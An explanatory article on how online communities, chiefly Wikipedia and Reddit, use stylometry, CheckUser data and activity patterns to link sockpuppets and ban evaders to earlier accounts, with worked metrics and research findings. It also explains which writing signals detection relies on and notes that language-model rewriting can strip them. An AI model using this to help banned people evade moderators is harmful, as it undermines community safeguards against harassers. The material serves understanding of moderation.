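# Language models, writing style and the detection of sockpuppets and ban evaders

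## How do online communities enforce a ban?

Stylometry is the statistical study of writing style, and its best-known use is to infer who wrote a text. Online communities also use it to enforce bans. They ban people who harass other members, vandalise pages or rig discussions, and some of those people come back under a new name. Moderators who suspect a return compare how the old and new accounts write, mostly by eye and sometimes with software. A language model (a program, such as the one behind ChatGPT, that produces and rewrites text) can now rephrase a message so that much of its author's style disappears. How much that matters depends on how heavily communities rely on writing style to catch returning members.

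### Accounts and people

Under Wikipedia's sockpuppetry policy, sanctions such as bans apply to "individual editors as people, not to accounts", but the software has no direct way to enforce this. A volunteer administrator can block an account, which stops anyone from editing through it, and can block a network address, usually for a limited time. The banned person can still register another account.

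Registering again is easy because most sites ask for little information. Niverthi, Verma and Kumar (2022), in *Characterizing, Detecting, and Predicting Online Ban Evasion*, contrast eBay, which collects details such as bank accounts and so may easily find a returning user, with social and information-sharing sites that are not built on people's real identities. Wikipedia has a reason not to collect such details, because a few of its contributors would risk their careers or physical safety if somebody discovered who they were. On Reddit, people open short-lived accounts to ask questions they would never ask under their usual name.

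Abusers benefit from the same openness. *Investigating Moderation Challenges to Combating Hate and Harassment* (Tabassum, Mackey and colleagues, 2024) analysed 115 threads in which Reddit moderators asked one another for help, and returning offenders were a common complaint. One moderator described a new account whose owner spent six hours urging members to kill themselves. The moderators set up a filter to hide its posts, but the person opened another account and did it again.

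A subreddit can make it harder for banned users to return with new accounts by refusing posts from accounts below a certain age or karma, the score that members collect from other people's votes. The rule also affects honest newcomers. A moderator of one city's subreddit rejected the idea because it would shut out people who had just moved there.

### Sockpuppets, evaders and permitted second accounts

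A sockpuppet is an account that someone deceptively presents as independent of their other accounts, usually to fake agreement. For example, one person might argue for a change and then support it from several other accounts. Ban evasion means returning under a new account after an earlier one was banned. Niverthi and colleagues call the banned account the parent and the new account the child.

Sockpuppets and ban evaders differ in timing. Sockpuppets run during the same period, because a faked ally is useful only while the argument is going on, whereas an evader opens a new account after the old one is banned. Wikipedia's volunteers file both under sockpuppetry, so Niverthi and colleagues had to use dates to identify the evaders. They started from 18,707 groups of accounts that the volunteers had each traced to one owner, and ordered the accounts in each group by creation date. They counted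 two accounts as parent and child if the parent's ban was the last one before the child was created and the child was the first account created after that ban. This gave 32,661 pairs. The method finds only evaders who misbehaved again and were banned a second time. People who return and edit politely do not appear in these records, so the records cannot be used to estimate how many there are.

Moderators can look for interactions between sockpuppets that run at the same time, which tend to reply to each other or support the same side within minutes. In ban evasion, the parent account has stopped posting by the time its child starts, so a moderator can only compare the child with the record the parent left.

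Some researchers use "sockpuppet" in a broader sense. *An Army of Me* (Kumar, Leskovec and colleagues, 2017) counts any account as a sockpuppet if its owner controls at least one other. It divides these accounts into pretenders, which pose as separate people, and non-pretenders, whose owners do not hide the connection. Only the pretenders are sockpuppets in the sense that matters for enforcing rules.

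Online communities often allow a person to have two accounts. Wikipedia lets an editor keep a second account for use on public computers, or a pseudonymous one for working on an article that would cause trouble at home or at work, provided the two never join a discussion as if they were different people. It also allows a "clean start", in which an editor abandons an account with an embarrassing history and opens a new one. If the old account is under an active block, ban or other sanction, however, starting again is ban evasion. Reddit users have throwaway accounts, which *Throwaway Accounts and Moderation on Reddit* (2025) defines as accounts that people open for temporary use and keep unlinkable to their main accounts. Any method that can link a ban evader's new account to the banned one could also link a throwaway to its owner, who may have broken no rule.

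Whether a program does the posting is a separate issue from ban evasion, since a ban evader may well type every word by hand. Wikipedia's bots edit with approval under their own accounts, which are publicly linked to their owners. According to Help Net Security's *Reddit declares war on bad bot activity* (2026), Reddit planned to show an "App" label on the profiles of permitted automated accounts from 31 March 2026.

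### One case, from suspicion to block

Suppose, as an invented example, that a Wikipedia administrator indefinitely blocks an account called Harrow Lane in March. Its owner had fought for weeks over the article on a local reservoir and insulted everybody who disagreed. In May a new account, Pelham9, restores a paragraph that Harrow Lane had defended. This is its third edit, and its comments end with "the sources are perfectly clear on this", as Harrow Lane's used to. An editor who remembers the quarrel suspects that the same person is behind both accounts.

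She opens a report on Wikipedia's sockpuppet investigations page and files it under Harrow Lane, the older account. A vague accusation is not enough, so she has to supply evidence at once in the form of diffs, which are pages showing exactly what an edit changed. In *How to file a good SPI*, the Wikipedia editor Blablubbs asks for two diffs and a concise description rather than a long account of somebody's habits with no links. She does not tell Pelham9 about the report, and the rules discourage such notices in most cases. If she had private material, such as emails, she would have to send it to the investigators confidentially, because nobody may post it on the site.

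A clerk, an experienced volunteer who keeps the investigations in order, takes the case and compares the two accounts' articles, hours of activity and wording. The evidence so far is all public, so any reader could repeat the comparison. According to Wikipedia's guide to filing sockpuppet cases, behaviour alone is usually enough for a decision.

Small writing habits can be clues to an editor's identity. In a September 2015 report on Wikipedia's sockpuppet investigations page, a volunteer cited a blocked editor's inability to tolerate other people's confusion of "its" and "it's". A year earlier, another volunteer had linked an unregistered editor to that editor's account by "the exact same turn of phrase".

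If the clerk finds the resemblance between Harrow Lane and Pelham9 strong but not quite strong enough, the clerk can endorse a request for CheckUser, a restricted tool that shows a small number of trusted volunteers the network and browser data behind an account. Editors usually justify such a request by saying that the behaviour is suggestive but unclear, or that there is reason to suspect further, unused accounts, known as sleepers. Clerks decline requests about obvious, disruptive sockpuppets, because an administrator can block those on sight. CheckUsers (the volunteers share the tool's name) won't check somebody who asks for it to prove their innocence. They also decide independently of the clerk whether a case warrants a check, and the policy forbids "fishing", which means running a check without good cause specific to the account.

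The CheckUser in this case agrees. According to Wikimedia, which hosts Wikipedia, the tool shows the IP addresses (numbers that identify a network connection) from which an account has edited, the other accounts that have edited from those addresses, and technical details that a browser sends about itself. She publishes none of this data, but she posts a grade, which can be Confirmed, Likely, Possible, Unlikely, Unrelated or Inconclusive. She reports that Pelham9 is Likely to be Harrow Lane, and that she has found a sleeper, Otterbourne, which is Confirmed to belong with Pelham9.

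None of these grades is conclusive alone. According to Wikipedia's page on dealing with sockpuppets, even a match shows only that two accounts used the same IP address and device, and behavioural analysis is the more important tool. An "Unrelated" result does not clear an account whose behaviour points to sockpuppetry. Sometimes the volunteers cannot tell one person with several accounts from several people with similar habits, such as friends recruited to take someone's side. In such cases, a 2005 decision by the Arbitration Committee, the panel that rules on Wikipedia's most difficult disputes, allows them to treat the whole group as one user.

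An administrator weighs the grades and the clerk's comparison, then blocks Pelham9 and Otterbourne indefinitely. A clerk then tags the blocked accounts' pages. According to the tag's documentation, a copy of which is on Chinese Wikipedia, the setting is "blocked" for a decision based on behaviour, "proven" for behaviour that leaves no reasonable doubt, and "confirmed" for CheckUser evidence. Later readers can see what kind of evidence supported the block, but never the IP addresses. If a CheckUser confirms sockpuppetry on two further occasions while an indefinite block is in force, the community regards the person as banned from the whole site.

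Volunteers do this work, and they do not have enough time for it. In December 2025 the investigations page carried a backlog notice, and a report from 30 August was still waiting for a clerk.

Some cases involve hundreds of accounts. In 2015 Wikipedia's volunteers uncovered a ring of paid editors, which they called Operation Orangemoody after the first account they found. Its members looked for articles about businesses and individuals that reviewers had rejected or deleted, often because they read like advertisements. The editors, some posing as administrators, then demanded money to publish and protect the articles. After a two-month investigation, in which CheckUsers helped to trace the accounts, administrators blocked 381 of them and deleted more than 200 articles. A paid-editing scandal that came to light in 2013 had involved about 250 accounts. Investigators suspected that a group of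 people ran the Orangemoody accounts, so even a perfect comparison of writing styles might not have traced them to a single author.

### Who can see what

Wikipedia's procedure relies on edits, which anyone can read, and on the IP addresses behind registered accounts, which only CheckUsers can look up. The site used to display unregistered editors' IP addresses in place of names. Since 4 November 2025, the English edition has given these editors numbered temporary accounts instead, as Wikipedia's temporary accounts page explains. Administrators, and other editors whose applications for access are approved, can still see the address behind each edit for 90 days, but they generally may not publish it. CheckUsers generally avoid publicly linking a registered account to a temporary one, because any administrator could then find out the registered editor's address.

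Subreddit moderators, who are also volunteers, have much less information. They can ban an account from their own subreddit, but they see no network data and work from posts, account age, karma and members' reports. Reddit's rules prohibit ban evasion, which *Disrupting Communities* says includes using multiple accounts to get round a ban issued by a community's moderator. Moderators usually need the company's help to enforce this rule against a determined person, but those in the threads that Tabassum and colleagues read complained that Reddit's paid staff replied slowly or not at all. Niverthi and colleagues cite Reddit's statistics for the claim that moderators identify only 10% of evaders. Reddit can count only the evaders it knows about, so the true share is probably lower.

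Reddit does share some of its conclusions with moderators by flagging suspected evaders with high or low confidence. fsvreddit's *evasion-guard*, an add-on that removes or bans flagged accounts, acts only on high-confidence flags because low-confidence ones are prone to false positives. It also does not act against anyone whom moderators have recently unbanned, since the detection can be wrong about them too. Reddit now lets people hide their posting history, so less of it is public. According to PPC Land's *Reddit at 21 Huffman reveals 23 million spam views blocked daily*, moderators saw bot farms take advantage of this in 2025. Reddit's automated detection does not depend on what a profile displays.

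Disqus, which runs comment sections for other websites, gave Kumar and colleagues data that companies rarely share. It covered the complete activity of nine communities, including CNN's and Breitbart's, with about 2.9 million users and 62.7 million posts, a private email address for every user and an anonymised IP address for every post. The researchers discarded the most heavily shared IP addresses and the accounts that used the most addresses, then looked for accounts that had posted from the same address, in the same discussion, within 15 minutes of each other, in at least three discussions. They found 3,656 sockpuppets in 1,623 groups. Volunteer moderators could not run this search because they don't have the company's data. The search is also of little use against ban evasion, because a banned account can no longer post alongside the one that replaces it.

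### Where writing style comes in

Writing style is public evidence. A Wikipedia clerk, a subreddit moderator and an outside researcher can all compare the same comments without access to anyone's IP address. Old comments also usually remain on the site after technical data has gone stale. Blablubbs warns that anyone reporting an evader whose old account has been idle for years must be ready to make the case without technical data.

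Style also seemed hard to change. A banned user can easily pick a new username and avoid a familiar article, but writers tend to keep their habits of phrasing. Kumar and colleagues compared features such as readability, word length and the frequency of small grammatical words, and found that two sockpuppets with the same owner resembled each other more than either resembled an ordinary user with similar activity. They had identified the pairs by IP address and timing, so their selection method did not create the resemblance. However, the sample would miss owners who kept their connections separate.

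Niverthi and colleagues likewise found that child accounts matched their parents in writing style and in the timing of their activity, even where the evader had tried to deceive. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because Wikipedia's volunteers had often linked the accounts by these same similarities, and an evader who wrote quite differently might never have entered the data.

Neither study measured what happens when someone tries to write like a different person. Doing that by hand means watching one's spelling, punctuation, sentence length and favourite phrases in every comment for as long as the account lasts, and most people are unaware of many of their own habits. They no longer need to know them if a language model rewrites their comments.

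## How does stylometry link two accounts?

A clerk who compares Harrow Lane's comments with Pelham9's, in the example above, reads a few dozen of them and forms an impression of how similar they are. Stylometric software gives their similarity a score. To interpret that score, the clerk needs to know how high it usually is for two accounts with the same owner and for two accounts with different owners.

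### Attribution and verification

Authorship attribution means choosing the likely author of a text from a set of candidates. Authorship verification means deciding whether two texts, or two sets of texts, have the same author. The report against Pelham9 is a verification problem, because the editor who filed it named a particular banned account. If a subreddit moderator thinks a newcomer must be one of 300 banned members but can't tell which, that is an attribution problem.

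Attribution software ranks the 300 candidates by how closely their writing resembles the newcomer's. One candidate always ranks first, even if the newcomer has never visited the site before, so some systems can answer that none of them fits. The task also gets harder as the list grows. *Authorship identification under domain shift* (Wang, 2023), a survey of the field, cites an experiment in which one method picked the right author about 80% of the time from two candidates and about 11% of the time from 145. Random guessing would be right 50% and 0.7% of the time, so with 145 candidates the method did much better than chance but was still usually wrong.

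### Style and topic

Pelham9 and Harrow Lane both write about a reservoir. A program that compares all their words will rate them as similar because both use "dam" and "spillway", but it will also rate them as similar to any other editor of that article. Researchers can easily miss this fault because authors in most collections of texts keep to a few subjects each, so a program that recognises the subject will usually identify the right author too.

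Stylometry programs can become much less accurate when an author changes subject. In one experiment that Wang describes, researchers tested a program on fan fiction, setting each author's test stories in a fictional world absent from that author's training stories. The program's accuracy fell from 100% to 44.6%.

Topic is still evidence in a ban evasion case, since evaders often return to the same dispute. But the editor who reported Pelham9 had already noticed the shared interest in the reservoir. If the software's score also depends on that topic, the clerk will count the same fact twice.

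### Counting small habits

The classical method is to count features that people use whatever they are writing about, such as function words. These small grammatical words, such as "the", "of" and "but", appear in nearly every text, often enough to give a steady count, and few writers pay attention to them. In a study that Wang cites, eight Dutch students each wrote nine texts on set subjects, and a program had to decide which of two students had written a given text. The program was right 81.5% of the time using 60 function words, and 88.1% using 50 function words and eight punctuation marks.

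Character n-grams are sequences of *n* characters, including spaces and punctuation. The word "which" contains the three-character sequences "whi", "hic" and "ich". A program can count these sequences without any knowledge of grammar, and the counts reflect word endings, spellings ("organisation" or "organization") and habits such as leaving no space after a comma.

Topic affects both kinds of feature. Wang points out that somebody who writes about the theatre will use the letters "th" more than usual, and a Greek newspaper study found that four of ten frequent function words varied with the subject. But discarding the other words loses useful information. In *A Stylometric Application of Large Language Models*, Stropkay, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a separate small language model on each of eight novelists and checked whether it predicted that novelist's remaining book better than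 the others' books. This reliably picked out five of the eight when only function words were left in the texts, and six when only the other words were left. The second result must partly reflect subject matter, but it probably also reflects each writer's taste in words.

Suppose the clerk counts four features in the comments of Harrow Lane, Pelham9 and Corvedale, an innocent editor of the same article. The figures are invented and are rates per 1,000 words. The last two columns give the site-wide average and the standard deviation, which measures how widely editors usually differ from that average.

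| Feature | Harrow Lane | Pelham9 | Corvedale | Site average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "the" | 62 | 58 | 60 | 60 | 4 |
| "but" | 9 | 8 | 3 | 5 | 2 |
| semicolons | 6 | 5 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| the sequence "n't" | 4 | 5 | 14 | 8 | 4 |

Each account is now a vector, an ordered list of numbers. Harrow Lane's is (62, 9, 6, 4). Cosine similarity compares the directions of two vectors. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. It equals the sum of the products of matching entries, divided by the product of the two vectors' lengths. A vector's length is the square root of the sum of its squared entries.

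On the raw counts this is nearly useless. Harrow Lane scores 0.9997 with Pelham9 and 0.979 with Corvedale, because "the" is so common that it swamps everything else. So the clerk standardises each count first, by subtracting the site average and dividing by the standard deviation:

- Harrow Lane becomes (0.5, 2, 2, −1).
- Pelham9 becomes (−0.5, 1.5, 1.5, −0.75).
- Corvedale becomes (0, −1, −0.5, 1.5).

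For Harrow Lane and Pelham9, the products add up to −0.25 + 3 + 3 + 0.75 = 6.5 and the lengths are 3.04 and 2.30, so the similarity is 6.5 / (3.04 × 2.30) = 0.93. For Harrow Lane and Corvedale, the products add up to −4.5 and the lengths are 3.04 and 1.87, so the similarity is −0.79.

Most of Pelham9's habits differ from the average in the same direction as Harrow Lane's, but by less. Cosine similarity ignores this difference in strength, and ignoring it seems right. Wang reports a comparison on 75 novels in each of three languages, which found that authors are identified by the pattern of their deviations from the average rather than the size.

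Real systems use far more than four features, often the one or two thousand most common words. The method is simple enough for one person to run on a whole website. The programmer antirez recalls a student who compared word frequencies on the forum Hacker News and sometimes found two accounts belonging to the same person.

Counting a feature loses information about how the writer uses it. Zeng and Nini (2026), in *Authorship Impersonation via LLM Prompting does not Evade Authorship Verification Methods*, describe the case of Jamie Starbuck, who murdered his wife Debbie and then sent emails in her name for almost three years. He had noticed that she used a lot of semicolons, so he used them too. Forensic linguists saw that his semicolons had a different grammatical function from hers, which a simple count would not have shown.

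### Style embeddings

A style embedding is also a list of numbers, but a neural network produces them without anyone choosing what to count. The network is trained on texts by many authors to give texts by the same author similar numbers. Studies of account linking most often use LUAR, which Rivera Soto, Miano and colleagues introduced in *Learning Universal Authorship Representations* (2021). It turns a collection of short texts into 512 numbers.

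The Reddit version was trained on comments from a million people who had each posted at least 100 times. At each training step, the researchers drew 128 authors at random, took two collections of comments from each, and adjusted the network so that collections by the same author had a higher cosine similarity than collections by different authors. Because the training doesn't require the network to identify authors by name, it can also compare people who were not in the training data, such as those using new accounts.

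Comparing two accounts requires one vector for each account's posts. The simplest way to get it is to compute an embedding for each post and average the embeddings. LUAR instead combines excerpts inside the network, which weighs them against one another and keeps the largest value in each position.

When a model learns its own features, it is hard to tell which ones matter. A clerk can point to a misplaced apostrophe in a diff, but not to the 212th number of an embedding. The numbers also may not describe style. *Can Authorship Representation Learning Capture Stylistic Features?* (2023) notes that training on a diverse set of authors encourages a model to capture style but does not guarantee it.

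The results also depend on where the training texts came from. Rivera Soto and colleagues ranked all the candidate authors by their similarity to a sample of one author's texts. A model trained on Reddit put the right author among the top eight for 66% of Reddit users, 69% of Amazon reviewers and 42% of fan-fiction writers. A model trained on Amazon reviews did so for 83% of Amazon reviewers but only 24% of Reddit users. The researchers concluded that such models are not generally universal. A good score on product reviews is therefore weak evidence that a model will work on Wikipedia talk pages.

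### From a score to a decision

To get a yes-or-no answer, someone has to set a similarity threshold and treat every pair that scores above it as having the same author. Wegmann, Schraagen and Nguyen (2022), in *Same Author or Just Same Topic?*, point out that cosine similarity has no natural threshold. Researchers usually choose one using pairs whose authorship they already know. *Grammar as a Behavioral Biometric* (2024), for instance, used the median distance between pairs in the training data. A lower threshold catches more evaders but also flags more innocent people.

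Several measures describe how well a threshold works. Suppose moderators test a method on 1,000 pairs of accounts, 100 of which share an owner. The method flags 120 pairs, 80 of them correctly.

- **Accuracy** is the share of all decisions that are right. The method was right about 80 flagged pairs and 860 unflagged ones, so its accuracy is 94%.
- **Precision** is the share of flagged pairs that really share an owner, here 80 out of 120, or 67%.
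- **Recall** is the share of the real pairs that the method flagged, here 80 out of 100, or 80%.

Accuracy is the least helpful of these when evaders are rare, because a method that never flagged anybody would be 90% accurate on the same test. Precision depends on how common evaders are. If only 10 of the 1,000 pairs shared an owner, and the method made mistakes at the same rates, it would flag 8 real pairs and 44 false ones, and its precision would drop to 15%. Studies often combine precision and recall into a single score, F1, which is high only if both are high.

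A method's error rates depend on its threshold, the score above which it flags two texts as having the same author. To compare methods without choosing a threshold, researchers draw the ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve, which plots the share of same-author pairs flagged against the share of different-author pairs wrongly flagged at every possible threshold. The area under the curve, or AUC, equals the probability that a randomly chosen same-author pair scores higher than a randomly chosen different-author pair. It is 1 for a perfect method and 0.5 for guessing. *AuthBench* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, also reports the equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where a method wrongly flags different-author pairs as often as it misses same-author pairs.

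An AUC summarizes a method's performance across every threshold, including ones too loose for a moderator to use. A method with a good AUC may still find few evaders once the threshold is strict enough to protect innocent members.

Accuracy also depends on which pairs are in the test. Wegmann and colleagues trained a model on Reddit comments without controlling for topic. Its AUC was 0.79 when the different-author pairs came from anywhere in the data, but 0.58 when the two authors in each of those pairs were taking part in the same conversation, so that topic no longer helped to tell them apart. Models trained on pairs from the same conversation scored 0.69 on this harder test. The harder test is more relevant to Pelham9, because the people most likely to be wrongly accused are other editors of the reservoir article.

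### Why the amount of text matters

Harrow Lane uses "but" nine times per 1,000 words and Corvedale three times. A 50-word comment therefore contains an average of 0.45 from Harrow Lane and 0.15 from Corvedale, so most comments from either account contain no "but", and the word can't distinguish the accounts in a single comment. Sixteen such comments contain about seven from Harrow Lane and two or three from Corvedale. Pooling an account's posts averages out chance variation, so the writer's habit becomes easier to detect.

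Bao and Carpuat (2024), in *Keep It Private*, used a program called LUAR to look for 100 Reddit authors among 68,000 candidates. LUAR placed the right author among its top eight candidates 2% of the time with one comment and 93% of the time with 16 comments, figures cited by Ma, Squicciarini and Rajtmajer (2026) in *Aggregation-Aware Synthetic Text Generation Against Authorship Re-Identification*. Eight random guesses would include the right author about 0.01% of the time, so even a single comment carried some information.

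The 93% is probably too optimistic for moderators. Every author that Bao and Carpuat searched for was among the candidates, whereas a suspicious newcomer may have no earlier account. They also did not hold topic constant, so some of the gain may come from learning what each person likes to discuss. Rivera Soto and colleagues got the 66% mentioned above on a different Reddit test, with 16 comments from each person. Their candidate comments had to be later than the ones they searched with, which is closer to ban evasion.

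Other studies also found better results with more text. In *Theory-Grounded Evaluation Exposes the Authorship Gap in LLM Personalization* (2026), LUAR reached an AUC of 0.76 on single blog posts and 0.96 on pools of five. In a German benchmark that Wang cites, F1 rose from about 0.78 for texts of 25 words to nearly 1 for texts of 900 words.

More text helps less if it was written in very different circumstances. People write differently on a phone than at a desk, and their style changes over the years. On another German benchmark in Wang's survey, the F1 is 0.90 for pairs of texts written up to a year apart and 0.69 for pairs written nine or ten years apart. An evader who returns after a long absence is therefore harder to recognise by style.

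### The likelihood ratio

A similarity score is not the probability that two accounts share an owner, and accounts belonging to two strangers may well score 0.95. Barlow, Nini and Manino (2026), in *Normalisation-Based Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Forensic Authorship Verification*, note that raw scores from LUAR are useful only for comparing one pair with another. Forensic scientists prefer to report a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the two accounts share an owner than if they do not.

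Suppose a researcher has 1,000 pairs of accounts known to share an owner and 1,000 pairs known to have different owners. About 90 of the first group and 20 of the second score close to 0.95. The likelihood ratio for that score is 90 / 20 = 4.5. A ratio of 1 favors neither conclusion, and a ratio below 1 is evidence against a shared owner.

Real data is too thin to count pairs at every score, so analysts usually fit a line through it with a method called logistic regression. It takes the labelled pairs and finds two numbers, α and β, such that

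log(likelihood ratio) = α + β × score

If α is −8 and β is 10, for example, a score of 0.95 gives a logarithm of 1.5 and a ratio of about 4.5. A score of 0.8 gives a ratio of exactly 1. A score of 0.6 gives a ratio of about 0.14, which means that score is about seven times as probable if the accounts have different owners as if they have the same one.

This step is called calibration. Barlow and colleagues compare it to weather forecasting, where it rains on 70% of the days for which a good forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain. The labelled pairs must resemble the case in kind and length of text. Moderators seldom have such a collection, but they may not always need one. Barlow and colleagues adjusted the scores of one grammar-based method with simple formulas and tested them on fifteen collections of text, including Wikipedia talk pages. The better formula beat logistic regression in about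 45% of tests, though it still needs a set of reference texts.

Ghatpande, Tsuge and colleagues (2026) explain in *Fusing Stylometric and Embedding Systems to Estimate Authorship Likelihood Ratios in Japanese* that the top half of the likelihood ratio measures how similar two texts are, and the bottom half measures how typical that degree of similarity is in the relevant population. If Pelham9 and Harrow Lane both write "the sources are perfectly clear on this", the phrase is strong evidence of a link if hardly any other editors on the site use it, but very weak evidence if half of them do.

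A likelihood ratio alone doesn't give the probability that two accounts share an owner. To get the odds that they do, a moderator multiplies the ratio by the odds based on everything else they know. If those odds were 1 to 100, a ratio of 4.5 would raise them only to 4.5 to 100.

Ratios from separate pieces of evidence can be multiplied only if the pieces are independent. A count of function words and a LUAR score for the same comments are not independent, because both reflect some of the same writing habits. To account for such overlap, Ghatpande and colleagues used logistic regression to learn how much weight to give each method. Combining counts with embeddings gave stronger ratios when the answer was right and weaker ones when it was wrong, in tests on blog posts of about 1,000 characters by 2,287 Japanese writers.

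## How well does account linking work on real cases?

Most of the texts in the tests described so far came from people who were not hiding, such as novelists, bloggers, product reviewers and Reddit users. A banned person who returns has a reason to write differently, often leaves only a few comments, and tends to argue about the same subjects as innocent users. Researchers mostly study such people on Wikipedia, because its volunteers publish their verdicts on suspected accounts along with much of the evidence.

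### Comparing comments

Solorio, Hasan and Mizan (2013), in *A Case Study of Sockpuppet Detection in Wikipedia*, collected 77 investigations in which administrators had reached a verdict, confirming the suspicion in 41 and clearing the suspect in 36. The researchers used comments from talk pages, where editors discuss the articles, because the articles themselves have a uniform style that hides individual habits.

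For each case, the researchers trained a program on the older account's comments, about 80 on average, and on comments by other editors on the same talk pages for contrast. The suspected second account had only about eight comments. The program classified each one separately and then took a majority vote, with a coin toss to break ties. It used 239 features, including the rates of 150 function words. The researchers had also read the comments and added features for mistakes that particular editors kept making, such as a lowercase "i" for "I", "a" where "an" belongs, or a missing space after a full stop. One editor, active in 2005 and 2006, left out that space under both names.

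The program was right in 53 of the 77 cases (69%), while declaring every suspect guilty would have been right in 53%. Its precision was 68% and its recall 75%, which implies that it wrongly linked about 14 of the 36 people whom administrators had cleared. Its F1 score of 0.72 overstates its performance, since declaring everyone guilty would have scored 0.69.

Removing the function words hurt the results most, followed by removing the slips. In a test on 49 cases, adding the hour and weekday of each comment raised F1 from 0.69 to 0.72. With so few cases, that may be a difference of one or two verdicts.

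They also looked for reasons behind the program's misses and found investigators' remarks on four of them. Two were tied votes. In the third, the administrator had written only "Possible", and in the fourth, the second account seemed to belong to a different person influenced by the first. The official answer was therefore doubtful in some of the cases the program got wrong.

The same team then built a larger collection of 623 cases, described in *Sockpuppet Detection in Wikipedia* (2013). Editors usually file a report only after seeing something suspicious, so most reports are confirmed, and the team found only 105 cleared suspects compared with 305 confirmed ones. They added 213 pairs of editors who had used the same talk pages and whom nobody had reported. These pairs should be easier to tell apart than editors similar enough to be reported. Even so, F1 was only 0.73, compared with about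 0.66 for labeling every pair as the same person.

A decade later, Mielinytė and Ross (2023), in *Detecting Sockpuppet Accounts in Wikipedia*, tried the same kind of features on 4,966 accounts, half of them sockpuppets. Their best program caught 38.5% of the sockpuppets and wrongly flagged 20.8% of the other accounts. However, their programs had to classify each account without an earlier account to compare it with, and the 2013 features were meant for comparisons.

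RoBERTa, a neural language model that they trained further on the same comments, did much better, catching 84.4% and wrongly flagging 9.8%. It is less clear what the model learned to recognise. Wikimedia's research page *Sockpuppet detection in Wikimedia projects* (2020) warns that models of this type probably tend to find abusive accounts that also happen to be sockpuppets. Recognising abuse doesn't show a clerk who runs an account. Mielinytė and Ross thought the error rate too high for automatic blocking, since most accounts are legitimate, and suggested using the model to choose accounts for human review.

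### Who posts alongside whom

Kumar and colleagues identified sockpuppets in Disqus data by IP address and timing, so their test did not rely on volunteers' judgement. They first tried to tell a single sockpuppet from an ordinary user who had written a similar number of posts in the same discussions, and achieved an AUC of 0.68. The two groups did differ, but only slightly. For example, sockpuppets averaged 12.4 words per sentence and ordinary users 12.9.

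In the next test, the program received one known sockpuppet and two other accounts and had to pick the one with the same owner. The AUC rose to 0.91. Activity features, such as how often two accounts joined the same thread, reached 0.86 without using the text. Features based on how the community had reacted to the accounts reached only 0.56.

Part of this success comes from how the researchers chose their sockpuppets. They included a pair of accounts only if the two had posted in the same discussions within minutes of each other, so shared discussions naturally help to find them. Matching the ordinary users by discussion should have removed some of that advantage, but probably not all of it.

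Sockpuppets with the same owner voted on each other's posts 9.35 times on average, compared with 0.40 for random pairs of ordinary users, and about 30% of them posted in support of their partner. Ban evaders leave no such traces because their old and new accounts are not active at the same time.

One result does apply to ban evasion. Kumar and colleagues found that accounts with the same owner wrote alike, and concluded from this that owners generally do not lead a "double life", with one account behaving like an ordinary member and another misbehaving.

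### Finding a banned person's next account

Niverthi and colleagues carried out the largest study of ban evasion itself. They extracted 32,661 pairs of parent and child accounts from Wikipedia's records, then kept only the first pair in each group of accounts so that a few people with dozens of accounts would not dominate the data. This left 8,551 pairs.

The median child account was created just under five days after the parent's ban. The median child made six edits over three and a half days, whereas the median parent made 15 edits over 18 days. A method that needs a large sample of the child's writing would therefore be too late for most of these cases.

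The researchers trained logistic regression classifiers for three points in an evader's activity. They trained them on the older accounts and tested them on the newer ones, because a moderator would also have to judge new accounts using past ones.

| What the classifier had to decide | Accounts it had to tell apart from the evaders | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Will the owner of this newly banned account return? | Accounts banned within a week of it, with no known successor | 0.78 |
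| Does this new account, after three edits, belong to a banned person? | Harmless accounts created within a day of it | 0.85 |
| Does this misbehaving account belong to a banned person? | Other misbehaving accounts created within a week of it | 0.90 |

They also tested three groups of features separately: dates and durations, editing history, and language. For predicting whether a banned user would return, editing history alone gave an AUC of 0.72, language 0.56, and dates and durations 0.49, which is no better than guessing. The accounts of people who later evaded a ban had been active for a median of 18 days, compared with four hours for other banned accounts, and had edited seven different pages instead of one. These people also swore less and chose less offensive usernames. Many of the other banned users were presumably vandals who made a few edits and lost interest.

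After three edits, dates were again useless, with an AUC of 0.50, so nearly all of the signal must have come from editing history and language. The most striking difference was in how much the pages edited by the two accounts overlapped. The Jaccard index measures this overlap as the number of pages that both accounts edited divided by the number that either edited. If a parent edited seven pages and its child three, with one page in common, the index is 1/9, or 0.11. The average was 0.12 for real pairs and 0.0001 for the same parents paired with unrelated misbehaving accounts.

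The language features showed smaller differences, and much of what they measured was subject matter. The Jaccard index of the two accounts' vocabularies was 0.118 for real pairs and 0.046 for unrelated ones. The researchers expected this because the accounts in a real pair edit similar pages. They also compared averaged sentence embeddings from the neural network BERT, which mostly reflect what sentences mean, and found a similarity of 0.91 for real pairs and 0.83 for unrelated ones. The measure closest to style was the average difference in how often the accounts used words from various psychological and grammatical categories, which was 0.035 for real pairs and 0.039 for unrelated ones. With thousands of pairs, that gap is statistically significant, but it would be of little help in judging any single pair.

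#### Picking the right parent

Moderators who know that an account belongs to a banned person still have to work out which one. For each child account, Niverthi and colleagues had their classifier rank about 50 recently banned accounts, including the true parent.

They scored the rankings by mean reciprocal rank. A ranking scores 1 if the true parent comes first, 1/2 if second, 1/3 if third, and so on, and these scores are averaged over all the children. Ranking 50 candidates at random would score about 0.09 on average. The classifier scored 0.97. Since a ranking scores at most 1/2 when the true parent isn't first, the true parent must have come first for at least 94% of the children. It was among the top five for 99.2%.

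This is the best result in the literature on ban evasion, partly because of how the candidates were chosen. The researchers picked the 50 most recently banned accounts, regardless of what they had edited. Most had never touched the child's articles, so page overlap alone would rule them out. A clerk in the invented reservoir dispute might have a much harder choice, between Harrow Lane and two other people banned over the same article. The list was also short, and attribution gets less reliable as candidates are added. The researchers found records of more than 1.3 million banned accounts on Wikipedia.

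The classifier was also given the information that the account was an evader and that its parent was on the list, which a clerk usually doesn't have. For the earlier step of detecting evaders, the researchers report AUC, which does not depend on how rare evaders are. In practice, that rarity makes false alarms common. The researchers recommend such tools only for egregious cases and only as a supplement to human moderators.

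#### An assumption about effort

Niverthi and colleagues found that parent and child accounts often had similar usernames, but they left usernames out of their classifiers because an evader can easily change them. They kept the language features, reasoning that manipulating language has "a relatively higher cognitive cost". They did not test this assumption. It was reasonable in 2022 for evaders who disguised every comment by hand, but having a language model rewrite each comment takes almost no effort.

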